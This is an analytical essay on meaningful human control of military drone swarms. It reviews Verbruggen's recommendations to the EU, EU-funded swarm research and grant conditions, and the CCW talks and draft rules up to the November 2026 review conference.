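To meet the first part, the officer has to know what the drones can attack and where, how much explosive they carry in total, and what they will do if the radio link fails, but not which of the forty drones will fire. The second part requires a person to think about the attack itself. If the software proposes targets and the officer approves them without the time or information to judge them, the approval is a formality. Boulanin and colleagues say such a weapon is effectively autonomous, even if it looks remotely controlled.

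A centralised swarm can meet this requirement most easily, because its leader produces a plan that software can show to the officer before the drones carry it out. With a chain of leaders, the officer can still inspect how work is divided among the squads but may see less of what happens inside each one. A swarm that coordinates by consensus could also qualify if the drones use an auction only to decide which of them will carry out an attack that a person has approved. If they also vote on the targets, the officer has to examine the result before any of them fires.

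Emergent coordination is the hardest case for meaningful human control because there is no plan or vote to inspect. It could still be acceptable for moving and searching if a person decides on every attack. An emergent swarm that selects its own targets is unlikely to be acceptable where civilians might be present.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli broadly support this order in their rankings, except that they consider a decentralised swarm fairly predictable if it runs on a playbook, at least in situations the playbook covers. They also describe CODE, a DARPA programme in which a group of drones recommended actions and a supervisor approved them, rejected them or asked for more information. CODE's manager did not consider it a swarm, but the same division of work could suit one.

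Supervision of this kind may take many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who recommend one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Forty drones with one payload each would need 81 people, which would defeat the purpose of a swarm. The OFFSET exercise suggests that steering a group takes far fewer, but its commanders did not have to judge whether each of dozens of real attacks was lawful.

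### Setting limits before launch

The best reply to Verbruggen's argument is that people can also control a swarm by restricting it before it takes off. The officer might confine the forty drones to one part of the valley for thirty minutes, allow them to attack only missile launchers, and arm no more than eight of them. The drones' software could make them land if they left the area or lost the radio link. Boulanin and colleagues list limits like these, as well as measures that keep civilians away, such as exclusion zones. Armed forces already use many of these with air-defence systems. Verbruggen herself counts limits on place, time and mode of operation as forms of human control.

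Ekelhof and Persi Paoli extend the reply to the whole command process. Before a swarm takes off, people set the objectives, gather intelligence, study possible targets and choose the weapon and the conditions for its use. The swarm then works out only the movements needed for its task. On this view, a debate about the operator's final decision leaves out most of the control that people have. Commanders routinely leave details to others, and the Indian armed forces describe their approach as centralised intent with decentralised execution.

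The reply deals with much of the problem. A limit on area or weapons reduces the worst possible harm, and nobody has to predict the drones' paths. Engineers can check many such limits on each drone separately, so they don't have to count joint states. Limits stored on the drones also still apply when the enemy jams the radio. Limits work best where everything that fits the target description is certain to be military, as with incoming missiles or warships in an area closed to civilian shipping.

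Hälterlein sees military thinking moving in the same direction. Commanders would state their intent, tolerate emergent behaviour within bounds and intervene sparingly, since too much interference can make a swarm less adaptable or cause the behaviour they wanted to prevent. He concludes that the law should stop treating human control and machine autonomy as opposites and look at people and swarm together. This is a useful reminder that the link between them affects what both do, but he does not say what such a law would require. A law that treated decisions as the joint product of people and machines could also make blame even harder to assign.

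Limits set before launch are much less effective if the situation then changes. If a family drives into the search area, the boundary keeps the drones near them. The boundary also depends on navigation, so an enemy may lead the drones outside it by feeding them false GPS signals. The wider command process cannot make up for missing knowledge either. If engineers cannot predict how a swarm will behave in a village, adding planners and lawyers will not provide that knowledge.

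In the SIPRI and ICRC study, Boulanin and colleagues conclude that users need to supervise an autonomous weapon, and be able to deactivate it, in all but the most static and predictable settings. They add that decisions taken earlier cannot replace control at the point of use. Verbruggen also holds that some control after launch is necessary, because a swarm can do far more after launch than an ordinary munition can.

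This weakens one of the main reasons for an army to buy a decentralised swarm, which is that it can keep working when the enemy jams its link to the operator. While the link is jammed, nobody can call off an attack in a populated valley. The army could program the drones to stop attacking whenever they lose the link, which would keep meaningful control but lose much of the swarm's resistance to jamming.

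## What the paper asked of the EU, and what followed

In 2019 the EU was arguing for limits on autonomous weapons while funding research into swarms, and Verbruggen wrote her recommendations to keep the two from undermining each other. The European Parliament had called for a ban on autonomous weapons. EU diplomats in Geneva wanted all weapons to comply with international humanitarian law. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, was looking for a position that member states with very different views could share. But the EU had funded defence research directly since 2015, and swarms were among its priorities.

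The two roles can coexist, since a government can pay for a swarm that watches the sea and still want limits on one that kills people. They conflict if the research produces a swarm that is hard to control and someone later arms it. Verbruggen also feared that the Commission's new department for defence industry and space, which she called DG Defence, would put support for industry ahead of tactical and humanitarian concerns. The department answered to the commissioner for the internal market and not to the EEAS.

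### What European money was paying for

The paper's annex lists seventeen projects that the EU funded or coordinated, and fifteen more that European countries or companies paid for. Some of the EU projects were civilian research with possible security uses. Others were joint projects between member states, run through the European Defence Agency (EDA) or through PESCO, a framework for military cooperation. The rest came from the EU's own new defence programmes. Verbruggen warned that the list was neither complete nor representative, partly because military secrecy had probably hidden some projects. The list shows that interest in swarms was widespread, but not what share of European defence research went into them.

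Ocean2020 received €35 million of the €90 million that the EU had set aside for its Preparatory Action on Defence Research, a trial programme that ran from 2017 to 2020. The project connected crewed warships with uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. Swarm operations were only one of its goals, so not all of the money went to them.

Verbruggen looked more closely at three other projects to see how much attention they paid to human control.

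| Project | Purpose | Attention to human control |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSWARM | Surveillance by mobile and fixed sensors, for example of a hostile military camp | Little in its publications, which dealt mainly with dividing tasks, communication and spotting unusual behaviour |
| ROBORDER | Border surveillance by a mixed swarm of robots | One paper on controls using virtual and augmented reality, while most others covered communications |
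| ASIMUT | Surveillance by a swarm of drones | A main theme, because the drones were to process more data themselves and so reduce the operator's workload |

Verbruggen concluded that some projects took human control seriously but that the EU did not require all of them to. For EuroSWARM, her conclusion is based on what the researchers published, and they may have done unpublished work on control. The ethics documents from ROBORDER and Ocean2020 are better evidence. A leaked internal review of ROBORDER considered and dismissed the risk that the technology might spread to others, but did not discuss what EU governments might do with it at their own borders. Ocean2020's ethics page covered privacy and human rights during the research, but not how navies might use the results.

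None of the EU-funded projects concerned armed swarms at that point, but one consortium's proposal to simulate a swarm that suppresses enemy air defences came close. An adviser at one of the institutes involved told Defense News that the consortium's members had had "heated discussions" about how prominent the ethical and legal side should be. The adviser said that a human would have to pull the trigger, but that a lot was still uncertain. The paper and its annex list the proposal under different EU programmes. The programme named in the annex had invited work on electronic attacks by drone swarms, such as jamming. Jamming a radar does not kill anyone, but much of the software for coordinating such an attack could also guide drones that carry explosives.

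European companies were already working on armed swarms without EU money, so conditions on EU grants could not apply to those projects. The paper's annex lists gliding weapons from the missile maker MBDA that can attack as a swarm, and a loitering munition that Rheinmetall and the Polish firm WB Group had fitted to a ground robot.

### Conditions on the grants

Verbruggen's advice to DG Defence began with the ethical, legal and societal assessment of grant proposals. Applicants to the Preparatory Action had to assess these aspects of their own proposals, which independent experts then reviewed. A guide the EDA issued in March 2019 already had a section on autonomy. Verbruggen wanted later versions to give more detailed guidance on human control and on how operators work with swarms, and to list the applicable arms control and export treaties. She also suggested requiring such a review for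 any PESCO project applying for money from the European Defence Fund, the larger programme due to start in 2021.

Regulation 2021/697, which set up the Fund, kept self-assessment by applicants and screening by the Commission with help from independent experts. It also ruled out support for lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against people. The Fund can still support early-warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes. The exclusion cannot be attributed to the paper, because Verbruggen reported in 2019 that the European Parliament had secured one.

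The exclusion leaves a lot of room for swarm research. It does not affect unarmed swarms, and an applicant could argue that a swarm built to destroy radars or empty vehicles does not strike people. The regulation also requires only that meaningful human control be possible. A swarm whose operator can cancel an attack over a working radio link might meet that requirement, even if everyone expects the enemy to jam the link. The defensive exception makes sense for drones that intercept other drones, since the targets have nobody on board. But the methods that let interceptors divide incoming drones among themselves could also help an attacking swarm assign vehicles as targets.

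Much therefore depends on how strictly the reviewers read each proposal, which is why Verbruggen asked for detailed guidance. The Parliament could do little to check their work because, according to Verbruggen, it had given up its right to scrutinise the Fund's spending, apart from annual reports and a full evaluation in 2027.

### Who reviews a weapon that several countries build

Verbruggen found that the EDA's guide did not mention Article 36 reviews, the legal checks that states must make on new weapons. It was also unclear whether states had to carry out these reviews for projects they financed only indirectly through the Fund, or whether each partner in a joint project did its own. Many states had no adequate review procedure. She asked DG Defence to clarify existing practice and press governments to meet their obligations.

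The gap is a particular problem for swarms. Suppose one country builds the drones, another writes the software that coordinates them and a third supplies the explosives. Each might review its own part and find nothing wrong, while nobody examines what the armed drones do together. A joint test of the complete swarm would solve much of this. Each government could use the results in its own review, but would still have to reach its own legal conclusion because the duty falls on each state separately.

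Governments were still discussing how to organise such checks in 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a briefing that SIPRI and Canada's defence department held during the Geneva talks that March. The briefing treated procurement as the stage when buyers specify how people and machines will interact and states carry out legal reviews. This is close to Verbruggen's point that these decisions should be made early in a project, though the briefing covered military AI in general.

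Finally, she asked DG Defence to make human control central to its research. She wanted better interfaces, better verification methods and realistic places to test swarms. One idea was software that shows operators the likely effect of an order before they send it. To show that the field had neglected such work, she cited researchers' complaints from 2009 and 2012, but admitted that she did not know what had changed since. Those complaints are weak evidence for a claim about 2019. The need was still real, and the American OFFSET programme later tested a new interface with a large swarm.

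### Swarms as platforms

Verbruggen advised the EEAS to bring swarms before the CCW. She thought the talks would now gain more from discussing particular systems and situations. Technical and military experts could explain what swarms are, how they work and what role people play in them.

She also wanted the EU to insist that a swarm is a platform, or a system of platforms, and not a munition. A shell or an ordinary bomb can do little after launch except hit or miss its target, so people control it mostly before firing. A swarm can search, wait, regroup or change its approach, and its drones react to one another as well as to the operator. Verbruggen concluded that some control after launch is necessary, even when a human has already chosen the targets.

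The conclusion is sounder than the category it relies on. The Golden Horde bombs coordinated in flight and so met her 2019 definition of a swarm, but they were plainly munitions. A loitering munition is both a small aircraft and a warhead. Negotiators could argue for years over which group each such weapon belongs in. It would be simpler to ask how long a weapon operates after launch and how much it can change during that time. Forty armed drones that search a valley for two hours need further orders, but a bomb that falls for a minute may not.

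Some of the discussion she wanted took place. In 2020, UNIDIR published a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that explained swarms to diplomats in much the way she had suggested. During the experts' session in August and September 2026, UNIDIR held four workshops in which delegates worked through realistic scenarios for the use of autonomous weapons. But UNODA lists no working paper or side event from the 2026 sessions with "swarms" in the title. Swarms may have come up in the scenarios or in debate, but they had not become a separate topic.

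### The conference of November 2026

The EU's own position was general. In its *EU Statement* to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, it called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons. It favoured a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the others. It named the CCW as the right forum and expected concrete results by the end of 2026.

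This wording differs from the EU's own funding law, which refers to meaningful human control. Verbruggen had asked the EEAS and DG Defence to work closely together, so that humanitarian as well as industrial concerns would guide defence policy. The difference does not show that they failed to do so, because diplomats have to choose words that the United States and Russia might accept. But a company could meet one standard and still be unsure whether it meets the other, and engineers cannot tell from either phrase what a swarm's operator must be able to see or stop.

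The EU's position in Geneva is also weak. All 27 member states are parties to the convention, but the EU itself is only an observer. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* that, before the review conference in November, Russia wanted to confine observers to a single speaking slot at the end of the day. It also wanted that slot to end if any state complained that an observer had broken the conditions. Russia objected mainly to the EU using its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, called the Russian conditions "a prospective veto".

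Member states agreed on more than they had in 2019, but differed on how far to go. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among seven countries that pushed for a binding protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. According to an automatic transcript of the experts' meeting on 3 September (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), France and Portugal accepted the chair's revised draft, and both stressed that the group was not negotiating a treaty. Austria called the draft a minimum basis for going further.

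The experts adopted their report the next day (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Human Rights Watch argued in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The review conference did not start any negotiations. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but decisions under the convention require consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a treaty mandate. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how supporters gave way during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate"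 and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to act outside the CCW. They could negotiate a separate treaty, as states did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. This would avoid the veto, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join. The outcome was a disappointment for the EU, which had named the CCW as the right forum and 2026 as the deadline.

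### One weapon or forty

In her 2021 article, Verbruggen argued that arms control deals with individual weapons and so can miss harm that weapons cause together. A swarm of drones that are each small, simple and lawful might do damage that nobody would expect from looking at one of them.

The experts' December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is a good test of this argument. It never mentions swarms, but it describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Forty armed drones that share information and divide up targets fit that description well, and an unarmed scout that finds targets for them could count as a component. The draft would also prohibit using autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. Because this prohibition concerns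 effects, it covers harm from the interaction of many drones as well as harm from a single one.

To that extent the draft answers Verbruggen's objection. Under the draft, states should limit how many engagements an autonomous weapon can carry out on its own, but it is less clear whether a swarm counts as one weapon or many. A limit of eight would cover the whole group if the forty drones are one weapon, but if each drone is a weapon, even a limit of one would allow forty attacks. Treating the swarm as one weapon is safer for civilians but harder to implement, because drones that have lost contact with each other cannot keep a common count. Designers would have to give each drone a fixed allowance before launch.

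The same uncertainty affects legal reviews. Under the draft, states should review changes to a weapon that significantly alter its expected effects. An army that enlarges a swarm from ten drones to forty may change how the group behaves without altering any single drone. This could require a new review if the swarm counts as the weapon, but not if each drone does.

The draft does less to meet Verbruggen's demand for control after launch. It asks states to ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A swarm that nobody can contact could therefore comply with this provision if its drones shut down after thirty minutes. But a timer, like any limit set before launch, does not let anyone call off an attack when civilians arrive. In this respect the draft allows states to treat a swarm like a munition. Other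 provisions, including one on human judgement and control, might still require a working link to the swarm, depending on the circumstances.

Another measure would stop the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human involvement. Drones could probably still hold an auction over which of them inspects a heat source, but they could not vote to move the search to the next valley. This distinction is useful for decentralised swarms because it separates the choice of task from how the drones carry it out. The draft's measures also include realistic simulations, interfaces that people can understand and operator training, similar to what Verbruggen had asked of DG Defence. Most of these measures use the word "should", and the group had agreed to them only provisionally.

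The experts changed the text again before adopting their report. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that, as Austria pointed out, dealt with manufacturing. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. According to the UN transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. The deletion matters to the EU as a funder because a rule on manufacturing applies before a rule on use does, while a government can still stop paying.

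The draft still largely leaves out two kinds of collective harm. First, an army could launch a hundred autonomous drones that do not communicate with each other, each with its own target area and a limit of one attack. They would not be a functionally integrated system, and each could satisfy the limits separately even if they all struck the same town. Second, when two opposing swarms meet, their reactions to each other may do harm even if each swarm complies with every rule.
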